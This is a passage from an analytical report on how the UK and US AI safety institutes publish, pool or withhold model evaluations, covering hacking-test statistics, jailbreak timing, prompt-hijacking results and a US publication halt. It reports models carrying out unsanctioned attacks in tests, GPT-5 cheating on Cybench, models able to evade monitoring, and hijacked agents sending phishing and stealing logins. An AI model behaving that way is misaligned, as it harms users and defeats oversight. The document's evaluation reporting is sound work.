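The intervals overlap between 31 and 60 percent. A true rate of 45 percent for both versions would fit the results reasonably well, so a reader can't conclude from these attempts alone that the newer version is better at this attack. The overlap doesn't show that the versions are equal either, because the newer one could be far better and probably has the higher rate.

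Two results can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap slightly, so it is safer to test the difference directly. If the two versions were equally able and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, they would differ by three or more successes about 37 percent of the time (Fisher's exact test), which is far too often to rule out luck. With 50 attempts each and the same success rates, the intervals would be about 19–44 and 46–72 percent, and the improvement would be clear. However, 50 attempts would be expensive at up to 100 million tokens each.

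The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. This is further evidence of improvement, because the earlier version had never completed it. UK AISI did not state in April how many attempts the earlier version had made, so readers can't calculate an interval for the comparison. UK AISI also published a chart of the average number of steps completed, which helps because it distinguishes an attempt that failed at step 31 from one that failed at step 3.

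The same caution applies to models with equal scores. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview each completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The interval for each is 11 to 60 percent, so one could be several times as likely as the other to succeed. Even a perfect score leaves some uncertainty. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on Zero Energy, which gives an interval of about 76 to 100 percent.

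The GPT-6 Astra result is probably more reliable. Help Net Security does not give the number of runs behind its 29.2 and 6.3 percent, but the figures are consistent with 14 and 3 successes out of 48. If those are the counts, the intervals would be about 18–43 and 2–17 percent and would not overlap. Readers would not have to guess if UK AISI had printed the counts beside the percentages.

These intervals cover only the random variation between repeated attempts at the same test, not how the model would perform on a different network. UK AISI wrote in April that its simulated networks lacked active defenders and commonly used security tools. Running more attempts on those networks would not have shown how the model would perform against either.

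The scoring rule can also hide a difference between two versions of a model. In the joint reports of 2024, the institutes often counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in several attempts. By that rule, both versions of Mythos Preview solved "The Last Ones" and showed no improvement. Readers should therefore check the rule before comparing hacking results from 2024 and 2026.

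### Results in developers' system cards

Institutes' tests also reach the public through system cards, sometimes without any report from the institute. A forum post titled *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* quotes Anthropic's June 2024 card for the original version of that model. The card says that UK AISI tested a near-final version and shared its results with the US institute. UK AISI's list of posts contains no report on the test. The forum post speculates that UK AISI had only shallow access, because Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned it. The card doesn't describe the institute's access, so readers can't tell from it whether this is right.

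A developer's model card can mention the institutes' tests without reporting any findings. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* presents the joint testing of the upgraded Claude as part of the company's effort to work with external experts. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) states that the institutes had evaluated o1 and that these tests were "not included in this report". OpenAI's wording is more useful because it warns readers that they are not seeing the results. Both of the institutes' joint reports carry a disclaimer against reading the tests as approval, but the developer decides whether to repeat it in its card.

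An institute's account of a model can differ from the developer's, as it did for GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reported that, in the company's own alignment evaluations, Astra was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, called the comparison between generations in OpenAI's announcement "unintentionally comical".

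Both claims could be true, because a model can break fewer rules overall and still be worse in one respect. UK AISI tested one kind of misbehaviour in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off, while OpenAI summarised its own tests of many kinds of restriction. OpenAI's overview also included bad news, disclosing that models of this class could evade its monitoring under adversarial conditions. But a reader who saw only one of the two documents would probably misjudge how Astra compares with its predecessor.

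UK AISI and OpenAI both commented on the same test of GPT-6.2 Astra. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes UK AISI's main finding on Zero Energy, that the model "could successfully compromise a more secure network without human help". According to TRT Haber, OpenAI responded that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version, that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, and that users needed an extra security review for wider access. OpenAI did not dispute the result, and UK AISI had disclosed that the safeguards were off. UK AISI was describing what the model can do, while OpenAI was describing what its customers can get it to do. Network defenders need to know both because safeguards sometimes fail.

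The developer decides what its system card says, including whether it mentions an institute's test, and can change the text later. OpenAI expanded the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It recorded the edit in a change log, which is good practice because people who have already read a document can otherwise miss a correction.

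UK AISI writes its own posts, although its unpublished agreements may let developers review or block them. An institute could deal with part of the problem by giving the developer a short, dated statement of its main finding and main limitation to print unchanged in the card. It could publish the same statement on its own website on the day of release, even if the full report takes another four weeks.

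## Reporting results pooled across unnamed models

An institute that pools its results can publish some of what it learned in confidence without exposing any one developer. A company has less reason to object to an unlabelled point on a chart than to a report that names its model, and less reason to withhold its next model from the institute. But readers learn very little about any particular model.

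UK AISI published its first large pooled report in December 2025, after two years of sharing results mainly inside government and with AI companies. AISI said the public needed data too because AI was advancing so fast. Developers had less need of the report, because they already received findings on their own models. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), those findings help companies strengthen their safeguards and make deployment decisions.

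### The Frontier AI Trends Report

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) combines tests of more than 30 models since November 2023, focusing on models released between 2022 and October 2025. The tests cover hacking, chemistry and biology, long software tasks, safeguards, and skills that could help a model evade human control, such as copying itself to another computer. The report also uses evidence other than model tests. Its chapter on society includes a survey in which 33 percent of 2,028 people in the UK said they had used AI for emotional purposes in the past year, and the institute used outside data to estimate the gap between open and closed models.

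Most of the capability charts plot each model by release date, and some also mark whether it is open-weight or a reasoning model (one trained to work through problems step by step). A line shows the best score so far. That line never falls, so a reader who looks only at the line will miss any new model that did worse than an older one.

Charts that compare models directly use labels such as "Model A", "Provider 1" or "Provider F". The labels do not carry over between charts. For example, "Open-source model A" appears in one chart on persuasion, but "Model A" in the following chart is a closed model. In the institute's May 2024 post, by contrast, a reader could follow the Green model through every test.

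UK AISI wrote that it wanted to show trends, not compare models or developers. It did not give confidentiality as a reason for leaving out the names, though it had tested many of the models under voluntary arrangements with their developers.

### Three headline results

Most error bars in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* show one standard error in each direction, according to the report's appendix. Testers normally ran each task ten times per model, worked out a success rate for each task and calculated the standard error across tasks.

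In the best-known result, the best models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about 50 percent of the time in the third quarter of 2025, up from just over 10 percent in early 2024. The institute did not state how many tasks it used. If it used 25, as in a similar comparison it published in July 2026, the 95 percent margin of error around the 50 percent figure could be as much as 20 points either way. A rise of about 40 points is still far too large to put down to chance.

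The descriptions of difficulty are less reliable than the scores. "Apprentice" means less than one year of experience in the report's summary but one to three years in its glossary. Expert-level tasks in the report typically need more than ten years of experience, but the UK government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes the first one a model completed as requiring "up to 10 years". The press release also starts the apprentice-level trend at under 9 percent in 2023, which matches the body of the report but not its summary.

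A second result comes from a study in which non-experts wrote instructions for a virology procedure, some with the help of frontier models and others with only the internet. The group with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. The institute reported the uncertainty better for this result than for the other two, but many readers will take the 4.7 to mean that the AI group was 4.7 times as likely to succeed. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20 percent of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean that about 54 percent of the AI group did. If only 2 percent had, the figure for the AI group would be about 9 percent. The institute gave neither group's success rate alongside the odds, and it didn't name the models.

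The third result concerns safeguards, tested by how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works for many harmful requests. It took 10 minutes for "Model A" and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, for "Model B", released six months later. The two jailbreaks worked about equally well, succeeding 98 and 89 percent of the time. The result has no error bar, and two models could hardly support one. Another expert might have taken three hours or twenty to find the second jailbreak.

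### What one chart leaves out

Another chart in the report shows how unevenly companies protect their models. Experts took 30 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in a recent model from "Provider 1" and more than ten times as long to find one in a recent model from "Provider 2".

A customer would want to know which company Provider 1 is. UK AISI wrote that such gaps usually come from how much effort a company has put into its defences and where it has chosen to use the best ones. The chart is evidence about a company's decisions, but outsiders can't ask the company to explain them because it is unnamed. The same chapter credits OpenAI and Anthropic by name for techniques that preceded the improvement in safeguards, so readers learn which companies did well, or at least tried to, but not which did badly.

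The chart also does not show whether Provider 1 fixed the weakness, which it may have done before December. Beaumont was slightly more open in his annual review a few days later. He named OpenAI and Anthropic as partners in biosecurity tests that revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", but he gave one total for both companies and did not report how many remained.

The institute had tested more than 30 models and chose two for this comparison. It acknowledged that progress on safeguards can look "rapid or very muted" depending on which models are selected, but it did not explain why it chose these two. Its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, but a reader can't tell whether this took half an hour or half a day for most of those systems.

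Test conditions also varied. According to the appendix, developers sometimes gave UK AISI a model before release, or with different safeguards from the public version. The institute didn't mark which charts this affected, so the 30 minutes could come from a version that no customer ever used. In the capability charts, the institute tested a later, probably better version of some models released before 2025, but plotted the results at the original release dates. The institute pointed out that this makes the early scores look too high and progress look too slow.

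The gap between the two providers also casts doubt on the 40-fold improvement, because the institute did not say whether Models A and B came from the same company. If they did, that company made a great deal of progress in six months. But if their developers differed as much as Providers 1 and 2, much of the difference between the models may reflect a gap that already existed between the companies. The UK government press release described the change as one "between model generations", which is a stronger claim than the chart supports.

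### The case for leaving out the names

Pooling lets an institute report on far more models. By the end of 2025, UK AISI had published only two reports on a single named model, both with its American counterpart. A pooled report covering more than 30 models may well include some from developers that would have refused to be named.

Many readers don't need the models' names. An official planning the defence of hospital networks needs to know what the best models can do and how quickly they are improving, and it matters little which company is ahead. The pooled data suit this purpose better than separate reports because the institute generally ran the same tasks the same number of times on each model.

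Naming Provider 1 in December could also have told attackers which model to use. This is a good reason to withhold the name until the company has fixed the weakness or withdrawn the model, but the institute could publish it after that.

Anyone with a list of release dates could probably still identify the models behind many of the points on the capability charts. The models on the safeguards charts are harder to identify because those charts have no exact dates, but customers would find the names most useful there.

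UK AISI could have filled most of the gaps without naming models or developers. It could have stated the number of models and developers behind each chart, the month of each test, whether the tested version was the public one, and whether the developer had fixed the problem. Using the same letter for a model in every chart would also help readers, but anyone who identified Model A in one chart would then know its results in all of them.

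### Named models and pooled trends in 2026

In 2026 the institute began comparing named models with trends estimated across many models. Its main trend estimate is the doubling time for the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated this at eight months, the figure in the Trends Report, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. The revision raised the implied annual growth in task length from about 2.8-fold to about 5.9-fold.

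UK AISI published the revised figure in May, so for about three months the public had only an estimate that the institute had already replaced. In the May post, the institute compared two named models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, with the trend. Both were well above it, and the institute wrote that it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend. Their success rates on the longest tasks were so close to 100 percent that the tests could hardly measure them. Only six tasks were estimated to take an expert eight hours or more.

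A trend fitted to a few models could depend heavily on one of them. The institute checked this by leaving out each model in turn, and the estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This check is useful for any pooled result because it works whether or not readers know the models' names. But the range isn't a confidence interval, and it doesn't account for errors in the task lengths. The institute had timed human experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

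Part of the drop from 8 months to 4.7 may come from a later starting point, which can change the estimate a great deal, rather than from new data. The institute measured the faster trend from late 2024, when reasoning models emerged, while the chart in the Trends Report goes back to 2022. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on a separate study by Lyptus Research, which found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 but 5.7 months since 2024. The 5.7-month figure is fairly close to the British institute's 4.7, which gives some independent support for fast growth since 2024.

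In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, behind closed models at 4 to 7 months. It described this as narrower than the 6 to 10 months AISI had measured internally for unnamed models released between January and September 2025.

Readers can examine the first range but not the second, because the post names the models behind only the first. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short hacking tasks. On a long simulated attack, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that attack than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not a leading model for hacking even then. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on that test was probably longer than the headline range. There may be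 similar exceptions, in either direction, behind the range of 6 to 10 months, and without knowing them it is hard to judge how much the gap has narrowed.

The same month, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the Chinese model performed significantly below the most recent frontier models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives a single average for the leading American models on one test, 76.2 percent. That average doesn't show how much the models' scores differed, since two models at 76 would produce roughly that figure, as would one at 95 and another at 57.

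### Whether there will be a second edition

UK AISI wrote in December 2025 that it aimed to publish regular editions of the Trends Report, and the government's press release called the report a regular publication. Neither gave a date or a frequency. The institute's list of posts did not include a second edition on 25 November 2026, and its website still advertised the first a week later.

In the meantime, the institute has published a narrower report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, in which Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked how easily overseers can catch an AI agent doing something undesirable. They found that many of the properties that make this possible were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

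The first edition of the Trends Report said that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks, but four months later Mythos Preview took over an entire simulated company network. A full second edition is overdue in this respect, because readers who start with the report, as the website invites them to, will get an outdated idea of what models can do.

### Models tested and models reported

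The table compares the number of models UK AISI has tested with the number it has reported on by name. The table uses the titles and summaries in the institute's list of posts, plus the report of 1 December 2026 on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. It leaves out models that appear only for comparison.

| | By the end of 2025 | By 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | More than 30 | Probably over 40 |
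| Models with a report of their own | 2 | 7 |
| Other models named as subjects of a shared report | 3 | 6 |

The first column is the more reliable one. At most 6 percent of the models tested by the end of 2025 had their own report, and at most 16 percent had a named report of any kind. There is no updated official total for 2026, but the institute's publications and a minister's speech identify at least 11 tested models that came out that year, which would take the total above 40. On that basis, the share with their own report had risen to about one in six, and the share with any named report to between a quarter and a third.

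The seven models with their own reports are Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, GPT-6 Astra and Mythos 5. UK AISI's October 2026 post on Mythos 5 investigates why the model pursued an unsanctioned attack during a test. All the closed models in the table come from Anthropic or OpenAI, and the others are Chinese open-weight models. The table includes no Google DeepMind models, and most of what UK AISI has published about them probably appears as unlabelled points in the Trends Report.

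## United States evaluations and the halt in publication

CAISI has not published an evaluation devoted to an American model since its joint reports with UK AISI in late 2024. It has published five evaluations since then, all of Chinese models. In June 2026 White House officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, but at least two of the five came out after that.

### The five evaluations

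The table covers four of them. The fifth is CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026, a week after the halt was first reported, so the assessment must have come after that report.

| Published | Models | What CAISI tested | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption |
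| 12 December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | Hacking, software, science, maths, censorship, adoption | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking, software, science, abstract reasoning, maths, cost | About eight months behind the best US models |
| 23 July 2026, with UK AISI | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Hacking | Well behind leading US models, ahead of GLM-5.2 |

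The centre may have published other evaluations that are missing from NIST's list of the centre's updates. On 4 June 2026, the list omitted the Kimi K2 Thinking evaluation, which had been on NIST's website for almost six months.

The evaluation with the widest scope, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones across 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of openly malicious requests that used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions that divert an agent from its user's task. Agents running on the DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents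 sent phishing emails and stole the user's login details.

NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* five weeks after Moonshot AI released the model. CAISI called it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. The two models tied at 40 percent on the hacking test Cybench, while GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent. Kimi K2 Thinking had the highest score of all seven models, including GPT-5, on one of the two maths tests, but CAISI left this out of its key findings. The model agreed with about 26 percent of Chinese Communist Party talking points when testers asked in Chinese, and with 7 percent when they asked in English.

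CAISI reported nothing about security or censorship in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. A company considering the model can learn from the evaluation how capable and expensive it is, but not whether attackers can hijack it as easily as they could its predecessors.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 only on hacking. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 vulnerabilities in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so on 20 of the 41. Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones", a simulated network attack, in one of ten attempts, so the 95 percent interval for its true success rate is about 2 to 40 percent. The model's safeguards did not block any of this work.

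NIST described the results as preliminary and wrote that the way Kimi K3 was hosted had limited which tests the institutes could run. Moonshot AI had not yet released the model's parameters, so the testers could not download the model and run it themselves. In a post that month, the AI Security Institute said the release was expected at the end of July.

### How CAISI measured an eight-month lag

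NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) gives the centre's method in the most detail. CAISI began with nine benchmarks in five areas, and says it committed to its set of tests beforehand instead of picking them by their results. Two of the nine are not public: the abstract reasoning questions, which the ARC Prize Foundation holds, and PortBench, which CAISI built to test whether a model can rewrite a program in a different programming language.

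CAISI then ran the model on rented cloud hardware with the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check for set-up errors, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one science test. It ran the agent tests with UK AISI's Inspect software and capped them at 500,000 or 1 million weighted tokens. UK AISI later found that even a cap of 2.5 million tokens kept the best models from showing much of what they could do on hacking tasks, so CAISI's hacking and software scores may be too low for every model in the table.

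| Area | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% (partly estimated) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| Software | PortBench (not public) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
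| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (not public) | 46% | No result | 63% | 79% |
| Maths | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| Maths | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| Maths | SMT 2025 | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| All | Ability score | 800 ± 28 | 749 ± 46 | 999 ± 27 | 1260 ± 28 |

The ability score in the last row comes from item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare students who have answered questions of differing difficulty. Each model has an ability, *θ*, and each question a difficulty, *δ*. The chance that the model answers correctly is:

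*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its chance of success is 50 percent. CAISI estimated the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. It gave each of the five areas equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its area.

It then put the abilities on a scale where every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds are about 12.5 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.6 about 75 percent.

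To express the gap in months, CAISI plotted the scores of 35 models, using 16 benchmarks in all, against time. It fitted one trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese ones. The Chinese line runs about eight months behind. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about the same as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. CAISI gave a margin of error for each model's score but not for the lag, which could easily be off by a month or two.

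CAISI's eight-month figure is also an average of very different results. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.6, which was about two months old, on four of the five science and maths tests. It was far behind on hacking, PortBench and abstract reasoning. The maths tests could hardly have shown a gap, because every model scored 90 percent or more. UK AISI estimates a gap of 4 to 7 months for leading open-weight models, but that estimate covers only hacking and uses different tasks, so it doesn't contradict CAISI's figure.

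### Two objections to the method

Outsiders cannot check the two private tests, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on both. CAISI gives abstract reasoning a fifth of the total weight and PortBench a tenth. If those weights apply to these nine tests, about 30 percent of the score depends on questions that almost nobody can see. CAISI promised a full description of PortBench but did not include one.

The best reply is that secrecy makes these tests useful. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, its model looked about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. A developer can choose favourable tests, and a model may have seen public questions in training. Private questions largely avoid both problems. The main result also holds without the private tests, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was behind GPT-5.5 on six of the seven others and level on one. Its ranking against Claude Opus 4.6 is less certain,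 because it leads on four of those seven. Readers also have to take CAISI's word that it chose the tests in advance, which it could have proved by publishing the list before the model came out.

The cost comparison can also be criticized for its choice of American models. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro only with GPT-5.4 mini, because it had excluded any American model that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. This rule removed the expensive American models, against which DeepSeek would have looked cheapest.

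But a comparison with a better and more expensive model would have mixed up price and quality. CAISI picked the rival that was hardest to beat on price, and DeepSeek V4 Pro still cost less on five of the seven benchmarks. Across all seven, its cost ranged from 53 percent less than the rival's to 41 percent more. The 51-point difference between the two models' ability scores is also small enough that it could be due to chance. CAISI disclosed its selection rule, and the result favoured the Chinese model, so it would be hard to argue that the centre rigged the comparison.

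CAISI counted only tasks that both models solved. This is a bigger concern for buyers, because a model that spends a lot of money on failed attempts would look cheaper than it is. CAISI also did not define "significantly", so nobody else can check that its rule leaves the same model.

### The share of tests that reached the public

NIST wrote in its announcement of 5 May 2026 that CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. If each joint report of 2024 counts as one evaluation, the public has seen at most 2 out of 41, or just under 5 percent.

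This ratio is uncertain, mostly because NIST did not define what it was counting. NIST's preceding sentence mentions tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", and "such evaluations" could mean any of these. It is also unclear what counts as one evaluation. The two joint reports together cover seven areas of testing, and if CAISI counts each area separately, the published share could be as high as 17 percent. If CAISI counts only work done since it took its new name in June 2025, the total excludes the 2024 reports and the share is zero.

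The total may also include Chinese models, although CAISI needs no agreement to test those. Adding the three evaluations it had published by then would make 5 out of 41, or about 12 percent. All these percentages are maximums, because "more than 40" has no upper limit.

UK AISI had also published individual reports on only a small share of the models it tested, at most 6 percent by the end of 2025. But that share rose considerably in 2026, and CAISI published nothing comparable on American models. Developers' system cards didn't make up for this. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some and reported them privately.

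### Why the reports concern Chinese models

The administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, and NIST cited that instruction when it released the first one. Open-weight models are also easier for CAISI to report on, because it does not depend on their developers for access.

The political explanation is that the reports serve as advertising for American companies. Lutnick used the DeepSeek report this way when he announced that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A Commerce Department that wants to sell American technology abroad has little reason to publish a similar list of faults in American models.

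Ease of access cannot fully explain why CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek but no separate evaluation of OpenAI's gpt-oss. Both are open-weight models, so CAISI could have published one for gpt-oss without anyone's permission, but it tested the model only as a comparison for the DeepSeek report. The instruction in the Action Plan, itself a political choice, explains the difference better.

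There is less evidence that politics affected the results. CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its closest American rival, and UK AISI, which has no such instruction, also found that Chinese open-weight models were months behind. CAISI has also published unflattering facts about American models, such as GPT-5's cheating on Cybench. The bias is mainly in which models CAISI reports on. A business that reads everything CAISI has published will learn a lot about the weaknesses of DeepSeek's older models but very little about those of the American models it is more likely to use.

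### How the halt unfolded

The first sign of tighter control came in May. By the 11th, NIST's notice of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had disappeared from the government's website. The notice was also the source of the figure of more than 40 evaluations. Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* that neither the Commerce Department nor the White House had responded to a request for comment.

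On 2 June President Trump signed the executive order on testing advanced models. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking ability. The NSA's director would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

A week later, The Wall Street Journal reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, had told CAISI to stop publishing model assessments while the government carried out the order. CAISI would continue to test models internally. The Journal cited people familiar with the matter, who also said White House officials had ordered the removal of the May notice. Hindustan Times republished the article as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, and a footnote in *CAISI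 Letter* (2026), from Senator Ted Budd's office, dates the original to 9 June.

Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, on 30 June, asking them to let the centre publish "to the extent possible". His office published the letter in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). He was responding to press reports, so his letter does not independently confirm the halt.

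CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned on 20 July. Three days later the joint assessment of Kimi K3 appeared.

The Associated Press later reported that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped, but Budd had asked in June. One August letter, from five Democratic senators, is public. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* says the letter was about restrictions on access to models and the government's testing framework, not CAISI's reports. The Associated Press may have been referring to a different inquiry.

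The halt looked less temporary by 8 November, when the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Some of its work still reached the public through a partner, Scale AI, which had released the DualChem benchmark that autumn. FedScoop reported that the government had chosen the benchmark's subject, chemistry, under a research agreement announced in February 2025.

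### What the halt seems to cover

CAISI's assessments of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 conflict with reports that it was instructed to publish no model assessments. The instruction may have been narrower than press accounts suggest, covering American models but not Chinese ones. That would fit the Action Plan, which the June order did not withdraw, as far as anyone has reported. Alternatively, the White House may have approved the July assessment as an exception, perhaps because UK AISI could have published its own results anyway. Officials may also have lifted the halt in July and reimposed it later, but no one has reported that.

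The narrower instruction seems the most likely, partly because of how the July assessment treats American models. CAISI's May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro named every American model and gave its score. The July assessment did not name the American models behind the 76.2 percent average, as Shen (2026) noted in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The institutes had switched off those models' safeguards for the test, and naming them would have shown which company's model was best at breaking into browsers. UK AISI had named American models in its own posts that spring, so the change probably came from the American side.

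This is an inference from two documents, and the centre could have made it unnecessary with a public notice. An institute that has to stop publishing can post a dated notice of which reports are affected, who made the decision and when it will be reviewed, without revealing anything about a model.

### Reasons and criticisms

The government has not publicly explained the halt. When the Journal asked, a White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross and said that many agencies were working closely together on the president's AI plans. The unnamed sources said that publication would stop only while the order was carried out. In November the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It has also declined to release documents on its testing framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

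The order's aims suggest a reason for the halt in publication. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims, including stronger cyber defences and protecting American technology from foreign adversaries. A public ranking of models by hacking ability could help an attacker choose one, or show a rival government which model to steal. These are reasonable grounds for withholding some details, but not every assessment of an American model.

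There may also have been a struggle over who controls testing. Some officials told the Journal that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say, and that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. At least one large company, OpenAI, wanted stronger testers and had lobbied to preserve CAISI's role, though this does not show that it wanted CAISI to publish. OpenAI's lobbying complicates the worry of some critics, reported by the Associated Press, that the White House might soften findings to please the technology industry.

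Budd argued that open findings help researchers and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objected on broader grounds, telling the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter of national security leaves out consumer protection, privacy and civil rights, and that officials should explain such decisions in public. If CAISI went on reporting only on Chinese models, that would address Budd's concerns but not Toh's.

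### Changes of director and questions of independence

CAISI had two directors and an acting director in four months. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lasted four days in April, according to Transformer. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed Burns after realising where he had worked. It is unclear whether Burns left the centre altogether, because Mitchell (2026) first wrote in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that he would, then withdrew the statement.

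Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, replaced Burns and left after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites a department official who indicated that everyone had understood from the start that the appointment was temporary. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, took over as acting director of CAISI and still held both posts in November.

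These changes did not obviously cause the halt. Fall was in office when it began, and he was still in office two weeks after Budd's letter, when there was no sign that the halt had ended. But a temporary head is in a weak position to argue with the White House about what the centre may publish.

The centre's position weakened further in the autumn. In October, CNA reported that officials from the centre would move to the White House. The Associated Press's November story cited two former officials who said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre formally remains part of the Commerce Department, but under an informal arrangement, outsiders cannot tell who approves a report or whether anyone outside the centre has changed it.

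Some people thought the arrangement could help by giving the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Kratsios had already told a House committee in July that the centre would benefit from more resources, as FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported, and the bill to establish it in law would double its $10 million budget. More money would pay for more tests, but it would not give the public a right to see the results. Congress could add a duty to publish to the bill, with an exception for classified material, which would give the centre legal grounds to refuse an instruction like the one in June.

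Cairncross, the official most closely linked to that instruction, lost his post in November. The New Republic's *Trump Team Axes Cybersecurity Official at the Worst Time* reports that his successor will be Kirsten Davies, the Defense Department's chief information officer. If the halt was mainly his decision, she could end it. The classified testing process would continue either way, because it comes from the president's order.

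## Deciding what to withhold

Every institute withholds some of what it learns from testing, and some of that should stay secret, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. The White House has not explained why CAISI stopped publishing, but UK AISI and its ministers have given reasons for withholding information, so outsiders can check how much secrecy those reasons justify.

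### What institutes usually do not publish

The AI Safety Institute (2024), as UK AISI was then called, described its policy three months after its launch. It would keep the details of its methods confidential "to prevent the risk of manipulation if revealed". It would publish "a select portion" of its results, with restrictions on proprietary, sensitive and national security information. In practice, institutes usually leave out the following:

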